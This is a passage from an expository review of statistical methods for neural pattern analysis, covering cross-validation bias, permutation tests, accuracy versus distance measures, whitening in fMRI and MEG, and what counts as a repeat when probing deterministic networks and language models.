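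Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, tested a common naive 95% confidence interval for five-fold cross-validation on 2,047 tabular data sets. Its half-width is the standard deviation of the five fold scores divided by √5 and multiplied by 1.96. The intervals' actual coverage was 55%. The multiplier 1.96 is too small for five values, but this explains only some of the shortfall, since coverage would still be 88% if the fold scores were independent and normally distributed. Without the division by √5, actual coverage was about 87%. Repeating the cross-validation with new folds doesn't help much. As Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) point out in *Model validation in machine learning*, this shows how much the result depends on the partition, not how much it would change with new data.

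### How accuracy falls below chance

Cross-validation can also shift the average accuracy. In leave-one-out cross-validation, the researcher fits the probe on all trials but one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for every trial. If the classes are equally large, removing a trial leaves its class in the minority. A probe that has learned only which label is more common will predict the other class every time and score 0%.

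Even a probe that ignores class sizes can score below chance. Suppose one unit has the values 0 and 2 in each of two classes, and the probe assigns a trial to the class with the nearer mean. Leaving out a 0 moves the mean of its own class to 2, while the other mean stays at 1, so the probe assigns the 0 to the wrong class. Leaving out a 2 moves its class mean to 0, so the probe is wrong again, and it misclassifies all four trials.

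This happens whenever the two sample means coincide, with any number of trials and units, because removing a trial moves its class mean away from it. Sample means rarely coincide exactly, so the average drop in accuracy is smaller. For 768 units of independent noise, the expected leave-one-out accuracy is about 37% with 10 trials per class, 46% with 20 and 49.8% with 150. Comparing leave-one-out accuracy with 50% therefore reduces statistical power in small data sets. Leaving out one trial from each class at a time brings the average back to 50%, though the scores are still not independent.

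Allefeld and colleagues attribute most convincing cases of below-chance accuracy in brain imaging to systematic changes between recording sessions. These changes violate the assumption that all parts of the data come from the same distribution. Splitting matched prompts between training and test data can have a similar effect in language models. Below-chance accuracy in these cases does not mean that the data contain "negative information" about the labels. True accuracy can fall below chance when the training and test conditions differ, as it did when Poulis and colleagues tested their truth probes on negated statements.

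### What to shuffle

A permutation test needs no formula for the variance. The researcher repeats the whole analysis hundreds of times, reshuffling the labels and recording the accuracy each time. The real accuracy is then added to this set, and the p-value is the proportion of the set that is at least as high as the real accuracy. Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2021), in *Better-than-chance classification for signal detection*, note that leaving out the real accuracy produces slightly too many false positives. A biased accuracy does not invalidate the test, because the shuffled analyses have the same bias. For example, if leave-one-out cross-validation averages 46% on noise, it also averages 46% on shuffled labels.

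*Classification accuracy as a proxy for two-sample testing* (Kim, Ramdas and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to shuffle when there is a single split into training and test data. Half-permutation fits the classifier once and shuffles only the test labels. Full permutation pools all the data, shuffles them, splits them again and fits a new classifier each time. Both are valid if the two classes have the same distribution. Half-permutation is much faster, but Kim and colleagues expect full permutation to have more power because it produces a finer range of accuracies.

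With cross-validation, shuffling only the test labels is no longer valid because it removes the dependence between the folds. In the case with four averaged patterns, each half is then right or wrong independently of the other, so 4 out of 4 appears in a quarter of the shuffles, although noise produces that score half the time. Shuffling all the labels first and refitting every probe reproduces the dependence. If the researcher also used the labels to choose units or settings, that selection has to be redone with each set of shuffled labels.

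The shuffling must also preserve the structure of the data. Allefeld and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 12 people looking at pictures, in which each run gave one estimated pattern per condition. They swapped the two labels within runs. Five runs allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations, but swapping the labels in all five leaves the accuracy unchanged, so only 16 are distinct. The smallest possible p-value for one person is therefore 1/16, or 6.25%, so no individual result could be significant at the 5% level, however clear the difference.

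The null hypothesis of a permutation test is that the two classes have the same distribution, which is stronger than having the same mean. Even when the means are equal, a probe can beat chance if one class varies more than the other, as in the earlier example of a single unit. With enough trials, the test will correctly reject the null hypothesis, but a researcher who then reports that the class means differ is wrong.

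Testing the difference in means directly doesn't fully solve this. Suppose a unit has the same mean in both classes, but one class has 150 trials with a standard deviation of 1 and the other has 30 trials with a standard deviation of 2. The difference between the sample means has a variance of 1/150 + 4/30 = 0.14. Shuffling mixes the two kinds of trials, so the shuffled differences have a variance of only 0.06. A two-sided permutation test at the 5% level will give false positives about 20% of the time. If the larger class is the more variable one, the rate drops to 0.3%. With equal numbers of trials, the two variances are equal, which is another reason to balance the classes.

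### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy measures only whether each test trial falls on the correct side of a boundary. A trial that barely crosses it counts as much as one far beyond it, so accuracy discards information that could help detect a difference.

Rosenblatt and colleagues used simulations to measure how much statistical power is lost by testing accuracy. The simulations had 40 trials and 23 units, and the class means differed equally in every unit. One alternative to accuracy was Hotelling's T², which is proportional to the squared Mahalanobis distance between the sample means. For signals of intermediate strength, a permutation test using T² had roughly twice the power of one using the accuracy of Fisher's linear discriminant, although both statistics use the same means and covariance.

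They also analysed brain recordings from about 200 people who each heard 20 voices and 20 other sounds. A test based on distances between means found 1,232 small regions that distinguished voices from other sounds, while a test based on a linear classifier's accuracy found 441, with 399 regions found by both. Both analyses used the same permutation scheme and error control, but nobody knows which regions truly differ, so the higher count alone doesn't prove that the distance test is better at detecting real differences.

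Accuracy tests lose some power because accuracy can take only a limited number of values. With 40 independent trials, the lowest significant score is 26 correct, which guessing reaches 4.0% of the time, so the test's false-positive rate is below the allowed 5%. In an earlier version of the paper, Rosenblatt and colleagues randomly counted some borderline results as significant to bring the rate up to 5%, but this added very little power. Averaging test scores over many resampled training sets helped more, but the distance-based tests still had more power.

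Kim and colleagues worked out the loss for large samples, assuming normal data, a known covariance matrix and an even split into training and test data. With N trials in two equal classes, p units and a true Mahalanobis distance of Δ, the power of the accuracy test at the 5% level is about

Φ(−1.645 + NΔ²/√(32πp)).

Hotelling's test with the same known covariance has the same formula without the π. With 300 trials, 768 units and a distance of 1, accuracy detects the difference 29% of the time and Hotelling's test about 60%. Testing accuracy takes √π, or 1.77, times as many trials to match Hotelling's test. A factor of 1.41 comes from using only half the trials for testing, and the other 1.25 comes from counting correct answers instead of keeping the scores.

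Ten-fold cross-validation wastes fewer trials. With a threshold that allows for the dependence between folds, it raises the power of the accuracy test in this example to about 45%. A test using a cross-validated distance, with the data split into ten parts, has 56% power.

AUC avoids most of the loss of power from thresholding because it depends on how the scores rank the trials. On a separate test set, it is equivalent to Wilcoxon's rank-sum test, which is almost as efficient as a t test when the scores are bell-shaped. With a single split, power also depends on the proportion of data used for fitting. In one simulation by Kim and colleagues with 200 trials per class, power was 72% with an even split but only 30% when 90% of the trials were used for fitting, because so few were left for testing.

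The advantage of distances shrinks when the data have heavy tails. In Rosenblatt and colleagues' simulations, it disappeared when the classes differed along a direction in which trials vary little. In that case, the best tests used the covariance matrix without regularisation. Kim and colleagues recommend a flexible classifier when data are plentiful and the researcher can't say in advance what kind of difference to look for.

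To find out whether a linear probe can predict the labels of new inputs, you need an accuracy or AUC, not a distance test. But accuracy also depends on how much training data the probe had, and it levels off near 100%, so Allefeld and Haynes prefer distances for describing how large a difference is.

### What a group t test can show

Studies of brain recordings often fit a separate classifier for each person and then use a t test to compare the accuracies with 50%. Allefeld and colleagues accept that this test can show above-chance average accuracy, but they object to the usual conclusion that the effect is typical of the population.

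For ordinary activation differences, that conclusion is reasonable. Some people may have a positive difference and others a negative one, and the null hypothesis is that these average zero. But true accuracy can't fall below chance if the training and test data have the same distribution and the folds are balanced, so the average can be 50% only if everyone is at 50%. Rejecting the null hypothesis then shows only that some people have a true accuracy above 50%, and they may be a small minority. If a fifth of the population has a true accuracy of 70% and the rest are at 50%, the average is 54%, and a large enough study will detect that difference from chance.

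Allefeld and colleagues simulated 17 people, setting the average activation difference to zero but letting each person's difference vary around it. The more these differences varied, the more often the t test on accuracies was significant, because it was detecting the variation itself. By contrast, greater variation normally makes a t test on activation differences less sensitive.

The argument also applies to squared distances, including crossnobis and the squared EDI. Suppose the difference between two classes is (1, −1) in one person and (−1, 1) in another. The differences average to zero, but both squared distances are 2, and so is their average. Estimates below zero don't change this, since they come from noise and the true squared distance can't be negative. Allefeld and colleagues include the Mahalanobis distance and the LD-t in their argument. The same argument applies to a study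 that fits a separate probe in each of several trained networks and runs a t test on the accuracies.

A classifier fitted on some people and tested on others does test for a shared difference, because opposite patterns in different people no longer raise its accuracy. But the classifier can fail even if everyone's brain carries the information, because brains differ in their fine layout. The same problem arises between separately trained networks, whose units don't correspond, but not between different prompt templates in one network, which all use the same units.

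As a remedy, Allefeld and colleagues propose a test of prevalence, the proportion γ of the population that carries the information. It uses the lowest accuracy in the sample, m. Let p(m) be the probability that someone without the information scores at least m by luck. Someone with the information may score at least m with any probability up to 1. The probability that a random person does so is therefore at most (1 − γ)p(m) + γ, and for N independent people it is at most that number to the power N. To test whether γ is no larger than some value γ₀, the p-value is

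[(1 − γ₀) p(m) + γ₀]ᴺ.

With 12 people and γ₀ = 0.5, this probability is below 5% if p(m) is at most about 0.56. So if the lowest of the 12 accuracies is about as high as the median for shuffled labels, the researcher can conclude that most of the population carries the information. With four people, the researcher can't reach this conclusion, because the probability is always at least 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

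Allefeld and colleagues applied the method to data from the 12 people who had looked at pictures. They could reject the hypothesis that nobody carried information about the picture's category at about 27% of the brain locations they tested, compared with 14% for the t test. At about half of the locations in that 27%, they could conclude that the prevalence was above 70%, the highest bound possible with their sample and number of shuffles.

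The method is fragile because it relies on the lowest accuracy. If 11 people have perfect scores and the twelfth has a p(m) of 0.9, the p-value is (0.95)¹² = 0.54. Counting the people whose individual results are significant is less sensitive to one low score. If at most half the population carries the information, the chance that a random person is significant at the 5% level is at most 0.525, and 10 or more out of 12 will be significant no more than 2.9% of the time. But this requires clear results from individuals, which the picture study couldn't provide because it had only 16 distinct shuffles per person.

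A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as having an effect. If the true difference varies continuously from person to person, almost nobody has a difference of exactly zero, so the prevalence is 100% even if most of the differences are tiny, as Allefeld and colleagues point out for normally distributed effects. Prevalence is informative when some people have no effect at a given location, but it doesn't measure how large the effect is in the others. Allefeld and colleagues therefore also report the median accuracy wherever they can conclude that most people carry the information.

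## Which pattern tests work best on brain recordings

Theory can rank the tests only if the noise behaves as assumed. In brain recordings, neighbouring channels share noise, signals drift during a session, and nobody knows in advance which differences are real. Researchers have therefore compared the tests on recorded data, looking at false positives, the number of effects detected, or reliability, meaning how well the distances agree when the measurement is repeated. A measure can do well on one of these and badly on another.

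### False positives on simulated and shuffled data

Nili and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, and they started with the usual test of the EDI. Studies compute one EDI per person and use a t test to check whether the average is above zero. The t test assumes that the EDI is normally distributed around zero when there is no effect.

The "around zero" part holds exactly. If all stimuli produce the same distribution of patterns, every entry in the table of distances between the two halves has the same expected value, so the diagonal and off-diagonal averages differ only by chance. But that difference may not be normally distributed, because it may not be symmetric. With 64 stimuli, the table has 64 diagonal entries and 4,032 others. Distances can't be negative, so their distribution has a longer tail on the right, and the average of 4,032 distances has less spread and less skew than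 the average of 64.

In practice, the EDI's distribution is nearly symmetric when there is no effect, because distances computed over many channels are already almost symmetrically distributed and averaging makes them more so. The off-diagonal average is less precise than an average of 4,032 independent entries would be, because entries in the same row share a pattern. With squared Euclidean distances, the EDI is the average cross-validated distance, and its distribution under no effect is exactly symmetric if the noise is symmetric. The noise in the second half could then just as easily have had the opposite sign, which would have reversed the sign of every cross-validated distance.

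Nili and colleagues checked the t test on simulated patterns in which all stimuli shared one underlying pattern. They varied the number of stimuli, the number of channels, the overall activation, how much the shared pattern varied across channels, and the noise level, simulating 10,000 people for each combination. A normality test quite often rejected the normal distribution, especially with few channels, but a sample of 10,000 can reveal departures far too small to matter in a study of 17 people. The t test's false-positive rate was acceptable for every combination.

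*Correction* (Nili, Walther and colleagues, 2021) supplies the figure captions missing from the original paper. One caption describes an extreme case, with 64 stimuli, five channels and 1,000 simulated people, where the t test was significant. Nili and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the EDI's mean is not strictly zero. The result is more likely due to chance, because the EDI's expected value is zero in that simulation too and they had picked the case as an illustration.

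Simulated noise is simpler than real noise, so they also ran the tests on shuffled brain recordings. The recordings came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which Haxby and colleagues also used and which measures activity in small cubes of tissue called voxels. In each of 1,000 rounds, they chose a brain region at random, shuffled the stimulus labels separately in the two halves of each person's data, and applied all the tests. None of the false-positive rates differed significantly from 5%. With 1,000 rounds, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, so the check would have detected a rate of 8% but probably not one of 6%.

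Shuffling the labels keeps the real noise but makes the stimuli exchangeable, as the tests assume, so it can't reveal false positives that arise because the real labels were not exchangeable. Suppose the scanner's signal drifts by a vector d during each run, and one stimulus always comes before another. The difference between them then contains d in both halves of the data, which adds |d|² to the cross-validated distance even if the brain responds identically to both stimuli. If the order is reversed in the second half, the drift subtracts |d|² instead. Nili and colleagues mention this second case as a cause of negative crossnobis estimates. After shuffling, the labels no longer follow the order of presentation, so the false-positive rate would look correct in both cases.

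Their evidence supports the t test for experiments with equal numbers of repeats and a properly randomised order. When the numbers are unequal, they advise against both the EDI and linear decoders, because unequal variance can affect both.

### How many effects the tests detect

Nili and colleagues compared the tests' power on the unshuffled recordings, taken from 17 people who viewed 24 pictures of objects, faces and bodies. They tested six regions of visual cortex with seven sets of pictures, giving 42 scenarios. The sets were all 24 pictures, the 12 animate ones, the 12 inanimate ones, and four sets of six. A test's power score was the number of scenarios in which it reached p < 0.001.

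Nili and colleagues combined eight ways of measuring the differences with three kinds of test: a t test across people, a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the EDIs instead of their values, and a shuffling test. Three measures used unwhitened patterns and five used whitened ones. Every whitened measure detected differences in significantly more scenarios than every unwhitened one, and the choice of test mattered much less. They reported an almost threefold gain, so the unwhitened measures can't have detected differences in much more than a third of the scenarios. The standard method, a t test on unwhitened correlation distances, was among the weak ones.

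As in Rosenblatt and colleagues' comparison, a higher count could include more false positives, but these are unlikely to explain the gain here. At a threshold of 0.001, a valid test would produce an average of only 0.04 false positives in 42 scenarios.

The size of the gain is harder to interpret. In *Open reviews* (2019), a reviewer of the preprint wrote that the effect "seems huge" and asked whether counting significant results had inflated it. A strict threshold can do that. Suppose the average EDI in every scenario is 0.63 between-person standard deviations above zero. With 17 people, a one-sided t test reaches p < 0.001 about 20% of the time. If whitening raises the average to 0.95 standard deviations, the test reaches that threshold nearly 60% of the time, so the count of significant results roughly triples although the effect is only one and a half times as large. At the usual 5%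 level, the same improvement would raise the power from 80% to 98%.

The 42 scenarios also overlap, since the animate pictures include the faces and the bodies, and every scenario uses the same people. Nili and colleagues tested the difference between the measures by resampling the people. The advantage would therefore probably hold for other people in the same experiment, but they did not test whether it would hold in other experiments.

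The shuffling test is narrower than the other two. It tests only whether the stimuli differ in these 17 people, or even in one person, and ignores how much people vary, so it detects more differences. It shuffles the labels in one half of the data and recomputes the EDI. With six pictures there are only 720 possible orders, so the smallest p-value should be 1/720, or 0.0014, which is above the threshold of 0.001. The formula in the paper counts only the shuffles that give a higher EDI than the real order, so it can return a p-value of zero. This raises the false-positive rate only slightly, from 0.1% to 0.14%. But a formula that included the real order could not have found a significant EDI in any of the 24 scenarios with six pictures, so the shuffling test's count of significant results is less reliable than the other tests' counts.

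None of these tests shows that the result would hold for other pictures. The reviewer in *Open reviews* points out that the usual t test treats the stimuli as fixed, so a few unusual pictures could produce the whole effect. The reviewer suggests resampling the stimuli as well and checking whether the EDI stays above zero.

A significant EDI shows only that some stimuli differ, not that they fall into two groups. Nili and colleagues describe a similar index for categories, the average distance between members of different categories minus the average distance between members of the same category. If the distances are cross-validated, a positive value means the categories form clusters. A linear classifier can also separate categories that don't form clusters. For example, two long, parallel clouds of points can be perfectly separable even though most points lie closer to some members of the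 other cloud than to the far end of their own.

### Whether the distances repeat

Many studies compare a whole RDM with one from a model instead of testing whether an effect exists. For this comparison, the pattern of large and small distances has to be reliable. Researchers usually measure that reliability by computing one RDM from each half of the data and correlating the two.

In *Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis* (2016), Walther and colleagues used simulations and four fMRI data sets to compare the reliability of classification accuracy, Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances, and correlation distance. The continuous distances were substantially more reliable than accuracy, and whitening made all the measures more reliable. They recommend crossnobis over both accuracy and correlation distance.

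They attribute accuracy's poor reliability to two causes. Counting correct answers discards information, which also reduces accuracy's power, and all the patterns can shift together between scanner runs. In the example with the four cities, unit 1 minus unit 2 was 3 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the threshold was 1. If this difference rises by 3 for every statement in the test run, the classes lie at 6 and 2, and the probe labels everything "true". Its accuracy falls to 50%, although the classes are still 4 apart. A cross-validated distance multiplies differences between classes, so a shift common to both classes cancels.

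Guggenmos, Sterzer and Cichy (2018), in *Multivariate pattern analysis for MEG*, made a similar comparison with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic field through sensors around the head. Sixteen people viewed 92 pictures in two sessions while 306 sensors recorded the field. To reduce noise, the researchers averaged the trials for each picture into five patterns. They trained classifiers on four of these patterns and tested them on the fifth, for every pair of pictures and every 10 milliseconds. They repeated this with 20 random groupings of the trials.

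Whitening raised classification accuracy by 5 to 20 percentage points. With whitening, three of the four classifiers reached peak accuracies above 90% about a tenth of a second after the picture appeared. The fourth, which treats the sensors as independent, did much worse. Whitening also raised the correlation between the two sessions' RDMs by an average of 0.07. Much of this improvement came from dividing each sensor's signal by its own noise level, though correcting for correlations between sensors improved it significantly further.

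The result depended on which part of the recording was used to estimate the noise. Whitening made the RDMs less reliable when the noise was estimated only from the moments before the picture appeared. The best results came from estimates that included the response to the pictures, with the covariance calculated separately for each picture and then averaged, so that differences between pictures did not count as noise.

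Correlation distance was at first the most reliable measure. Without cross-validation, its reliability was 0.057 higher than that of the Euclidean distance. But the responses to all pictures share a component, because something appears on the screen each time, and correlation distance is sensitive to this component. A picture that evokes it only weakly will seem far from every other picture in both sessions, so the RDMs will agree even though this agreement doesn't reflect how the pictures differ from each other. After Guggenmos and colleagues subtracted the average response to all pictures, the advantage disappeared. The Euclidean distance was then more reliable by 0.007, but this difference was not significant.

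This subtraction introduces an artificial negative correlation between the remaining patterns, which is −1/(N − 1) on average for N conditions of pure noise. That is only −0.011 for 92 pictures. When there are just two conditions, the patterns become exact opposites, so their correlation is −1 and their correlation distance is 2, whatever the data. Guggenmos and colleagues used the subtraction only as a check and don't recommend it for general use.

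Cross-validation removes the bias in distances but doesn't make them more repeatable. In the MEG data, it lowered the reliability of Euclidean distance by 0.005, which was not significant, and of correlation distance by 0.059. Guggenmos and colleagues therefore recommend the crossnobis distance, which is the cross-validated Euclidean distance on whitened data, and advise against cross-validating correlation distance.

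The ranking also depends on how one defines agreement. A correlation between RDMs ignores the overall size of the distances. When Guggenmos and colleagues compared the actual values, accuracy was more reliable than most distances, probably because it can't take extreme values. Reliability alone is a poor reason to choose a measure, because a procedure that returned 70% for every pair of pictures would give perfectly consistent results but no information about the pictures.

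Low reliability can also look like a real difference between groups, because a noisy RDM will resemble the typical RDM less, even if its distances are unbiased. *Cutting a nerve of the hand alters the organization of digit maps* reports that patients' RDMs for the fingers were less typical than expected, even for the uninjured hand. The researchers had used crossnobis distances, but they still checked whether the patients' RDMs were less stable from run to run.

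### When whitening makes the distances less reliable

In *The unreliable influence of multivariate noise normalization on the reliability of neural dissimilarity*, Ritchie, Lee Masson and colleagues (2021) tested whether the benefit of whitening holds more widely. They reanalysed three of their own fMRI data sets, computing four measures with and without whitening: correlation distance, the accuracy of a linear discriminant, the cross-validated Euclidean distance, and a cross-validated Mahalanobis distance that uses the scatter of repeated trials. The table shows how whitening affected agreement between each person's odd and even runs.

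| | Striped patterns | Objects | Videos of touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 14 | 21 |
| Stimuli | 16 | 54 | 75 |
| Runs per person | 12 | 16 (one person 14) | 6 |
| Region | early visual cortex | object-selective visual cortex | temporoparietal junction, involved in social cognition |
| Effect of whitening | higher for all four measures | higher for the two cross-validated distances | lower overall; significant by itself only for correlation distance |

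Agreement between different people's RDMs followed a similar pattern. Whitening increased this agreement in the first two data sets for every measure except accuracy, and reduced it in the third for all four measures.

The small number of runs in the touch data doesn't seem to explain why whitening did harm there. When Ritchie and colleagues cut the first data set to six runs, whitening still greatly improved the two cross-validated distances. The effect of whitening also varied by brain region, with no simple pattern. In the early visual cortex of the people who watched the touch videos, whitening had no significant effect on agreement between runs. In a parietal region of the people who viewed objects, it lowered agreement. Dividing each voxel by its own noise level, without correcting for correlations, did not significantly change reliability in the touch data, so the correction for correlations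 probably caused the harm.

One possible cause is that the touch recordings had been resampled from 2.7 mm to 2 mm voxels. Resampling fills in values by interpolation, which makes neighbouring voxels nearly redundant, and whitening then magnifies the tiny differences between them. Ritchie and colleagues found that the distance between voxels accounted for over a third of the variance in their noise covariances in this data set, though they note that the resampling may have inflated the figure.

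But whitening can make differences harder to detect even if the noise estimate is perfect. In the earlier example of two units with a covariance of 0.6, whitening changes the squared distance from 8 to 20 for a difference of (2, −2) and from 8 to 5 for one of (2, 2). When there is no effect, the standard deviation of a cross-validated estimate is proportional to √tr(ΣΣ), which whitening reduces from √2.72 = 1.65 to √2 = 1.41. Relative to this standard deviation, whitening makes the distance for (2, −2) almost three times as large and the distance for (2, 2) 27% smaller. Whitening therefore helps when the stimuli differ in directions with little noise and hurts when they differ in the directions with the most noise. Brain recordings could contain either kind of difference.

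The two groups' results don't directly contradict each other, because Nili and colleagues counted significant effects, while Ritchie and colleagues mainly measured reliability. Ritchie and colleagues also found that whitening tended to make the EDI for correlation distance smaller, but they didn't compare how often it was significant. A smaller EDI can still be easier to detect, because whitening also changes how much the EDI varies from person to person.

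Ritchie and colleagues cite other mixed results, including a 2018 finding by Charest and colleagues that whitening reduced reliability unless it was combined with GLMdenoise. This method estimates sources of noise from voxels whose activity the stimuli don't predict. In the new analysis, GLMdenoise significantly improved the reliability of correlation distance in the object and touch data. Some of that improvement probably came from estimating one response per stimulus from all the runs together, as GLMdenoise does, because doing so without the noise correction also helped.

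Ritchie and colleagues advise caution about adding analysis steps and conclude that whitening doesn't always help, despite its reputation. There is good evidence that it increased statistical power in one visual experiment and improved reliability in several data sets, but not all. Researchers with repeated measurements can check directly whether whitening improves reliability before deciding to use it, as long as they don't choose based on which version gives the result they want.

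### Why correlation distance can suit fMRI

Most of this evidence counts against correlation distance, but there is a good reason to use one of its steps on fMRI data, which is subtracting each pattern's mean over all its voxels. Each voxel pools the activity of many thousands of neurons, so distances between voxel patterns can differ from distances between the underlying neural patterns. A December 2024 preprint from Kriegeskorte's group shows that subtracting the mean can undo this distortion.

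A simple model shows how. Suppose each voxel adds up the activity of all the neurons with random positive weights, drawn independently for each neuron and voxel, with mean m and variance s². If neuron i responds differently to two stimuli by δᵢ, the expected squared difference in one voxel is

s² Σ δᵢ² + m² (Σ δᵢ)².

The first term is proportional to the squared distance between the neural patterns, which is what the researcher wants to measure. The second depends only on the total change in activity, and it can be very large because the changes of all the neurons are added together before being squared.

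For example, with 1,000 neurons and weights spread evenly between 0 and 1, m is 0.5 and s² is 1/12. In one pair of stimuli, half the neurons respond more strongly to the second stimulus by 1 and half respond more weakly by 1. In another pair, all of them respond more strongly by 1. The squared neural distance is 1,000 for both pairs, but the expected squared difference in a voxel is 83 for the first pair and about 250,000 for the second, which is about 3,000 times as large.

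The second term comes from the average weight multiplied by the total change, which is the same in every voxel, so subtracting each pattern's mean over the voxels removes it. This leaves the variance across voxels, s² Σ δᵢ², which is 83 for both pairs. The data still reflect the uniform change in activity, because voxels with larger total weights respond to it more strongly. If the weights are independent, the remaining distances are on average exactly proportional to the neural distances.

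Correlation distance also subtracts each pattern's mean before comparing two patterns, which helps explain why it has worked well in fMRI. It then divides by the patterns' lengths, but the argument for subtracting the mean doesn't justify that step. A researcher could instead subtract the mean and compute a cross-validated Euclidean distance. Guggenmos and colleagues tried a different subtraction, which removed each sensor's average response to all pictures. The argument applies only to recordings that pool many neurons, whereas in a network layer the researcher can read every unit separately.

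## What counts as noise in a network that gives the same answer every time

In brain recordings, the same picture produces a different pattern each time, and the exemplar discriminability index (EDI) compares this spread with the distances between the patterns for different pictures. A trained network has no such spread. If a researcher enters "The city of Toronto is in Canada" twice, every unit takes the same value both times, apart from occasional rounding differences in the last digits. Chatbots answer the same question in different ways only because the software draws each new token at random from the probabilities that the model has computed, while the activations for a given text stay the same.

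With identical repeats, the exemplar test can't fail. The patterns of stimulus i in the two halves of the data, aᵢ and bᵢ, are then equal, so the diagonal of the table of distances contains only zeros, and the cross-validated distance becomes

(aᵢ − aⱼ)·(bᵢ − bⱼ) = |aᵢ − aⱼ|²,

which is positive as soon as one unit differs. A shuffling test gives about the smallest p-value that the number of shuffles allows, because any reordering replaces some of the zeros with positive distances. The result would be the same for a network with random weights, or for the pixels of two photographs that no network has processed. In Llama models, all sentences that end in a full stop have the same last-token pattern at the input. Once the first layer has mixed in information from earlier tokens, practically any two sentences differ, and the exemplar test would count them as discriminable.

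Duong, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks*, describe a noisy network as a function that maps each input to a probability distribution over patterns. The more the distributions for two inputs overlap, the harder the inputs are to tell apart. As the noise shrinks to zero, each distribution shrinks to a point, and two different points never overlap. Some measures of the difference between distributions then no longer depend on how far apart the points are. For example, the total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1, is 1 for any two different points, however close they are.

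Raw distances can still be useful for ranking. *Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) compares the distance between two images' activations with people's reaction times, assuming that a larger distance makes the images easier to tell apart. But the scale of a raw distance is arbitrary, since doubling every activation in a layer doubles the Euclidean distances without adding any information.

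Results from a network without noise are still uncertain, because a different set of inputs would have given a different result. In *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023) studied distances between whole networks, assuming at first that the networks are deterministic and that only the choice of inputs is random. In their worst case, halving the error takes four times as many inputs, and wider layers need more inputs than narrow ones. For noisy networks, they run each input twice and multiply the two responses, which removes the noise as a cross-validated distance does. In a deterministic network, the second run gives the same response as the first, so the error from the choice of inputs remains.

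### What to use as a repeat

The test can fail only if something varies between repeats. What the researcher varies determines what the result can generalise to.

| Repeat | What varies | Population to which the result generalises |
|---|---|---|
| Same input again | nothing | none |
| Same input with random noise added | the noise | noisy versions of these inputs |
| Same input with dropout | which units are switched off | random dropout masks, for this network and these inputs |
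| Paraphrase | the wording | similar rewordings of these statements |
| Another input expressing the concept | wording and content | other inputs from the same source |
| Another training run | initial weights, sometimes the order of the training data | networks trained in the same way, tested on these inputs |

Duong and colleagues used the second option, adding random noise to the images shown to deterministic image classifiers. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, used dropout, which randomly switches off units. Dropout is normally active only during training, but they also left it on while recording activations. Both methods produce a spread, but the researcher sets its size. With little enough noise, any two inputs can be told apart again. In Duong and colleagues' comparison of 339 networks, the noise level also affected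 which networks looked similar. Using the same dropout rate as in training is less arbitrary, but the resulting spread still provides no information about other inputs.

**Paraphrases** keep a statement's meaning but change its wording. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) uses three sets of sentences: originals, their paraphrases, and "syntax twins", which match the originals in grammatical structure. It checks whether sentences that are close neighbours in one set have counterparts that are close neighbours in another. The repeat is the paraphrase when testing a claim about meaning and the syntax twin when testing a claim about grammar.

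The amount of noise also depends on how much the wording changes. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) uses five versions of each correct and incorrect answer to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. In layer 20 of the language model Qwen2-7B, the variance between correct and incorrect answers was 4,224, compared with 243 between versions of the same answer, a ratio of 17.4. This ratio is weaker evidence than it may seem that the layer separates correct from incorrect answers regardless of style, because the variances come from a subspace fitted to separate the two classes, and four of the five versions only put a phrase such as "To be precise" in front of the unchanged answer. A probe's AUC fell from 0.998 on its training answers to 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions, but this drop combines the effects of the rewording and the new questions.

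*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reworded the questions more thoroughly, by replacing words, changing the sentence structure, or translating the questions into another language and back. In models trained further on incorrect answers, a direction meant to capture honesty had an AUC of at least 0.9997 on the original kind of question. On 106 reworded questions, the AUC was between 0.52 and 0.59 for every model and every kind of rewording. If each question supplies one example of each class, the AUC from guessing has a standard error of about 0.04, so most of these values are compatible with guessing. The two papers don't contradict each other, because they tested different models and different directions. But a result that holds when a few words are added to a question may not hold when the question is really paraphrased.

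**Other inputs expressing the concept** are the right repeats for most claims about concepts. For "true", a repeat is another true statement. Mehrer and colleagues' category clustering index works like this. It resembles Nili and colleagues' index for categories, but it also divides by the sum of the average distances across and within categories:

(across − within) / (across + within).

For the four sentences about cities, the index computed from the squared distances is (12 − 8)/(12 + 8) = 0.2. If the repeats were identical inputs, the within-category distance would be zero and the index would be 1, its maximum, for every network.

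*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) treats whole concepts as the sample. It uses 24 concepts in 12 matched pairs, such as Paris and Tokyo, with about three to eight sentences for each concept in Chinese and English. Some sentences describe the concept without naming it, such as "the city where the Eiffel Tower stands". The confidence intervals come from resampling the concepts, so they show how the result might change with other concepts, but not with other sentences about the same concepts. If the concepts in a pair serve as each other's controls, resampling whole pairs would be safer.

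For claims about a type of network, a repeat measurement comes from **another training run**. Mehrer and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their initial random weights. All ten had similar accuracy (84.4% to 85.9%), but in the last layer the RDMs of two networks shared only 44% of their variance on average. This disagreement came mostly from how individual images were arranged within their categories. Averaging the patterns within each category first raised the shared variance to 88%. A claim about category means is therefore more likely to hold in another training run than a claim about single images, at least for categories that the network learned to classify. Fung, Murty and Rahnev (2025), in *Large behavioral differences among deep neural networks that share the same architecture*, report that such networks can also behave very differently.

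Dropout cannot replace new training runs. Mehrer and colleagues trained networks with dropout and averaged ten dropout samples for each, but the networks still shared at most 68% of their variance. The researchers recommend treating networks like participants in an experiment and studying several of them.

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) make the same point about language models in *The MultiBERTs*. They trained 25 versions of BERT, an early language model from Google, each with different initial weights and a different order of training data. They distinguish claims about one trained network from claims about the procedure that produced it, which require evidence from more than one network. Training each version took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips, and current models are far larger, so researchers rarely have more than one training run to study.

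### Brains and networks compared

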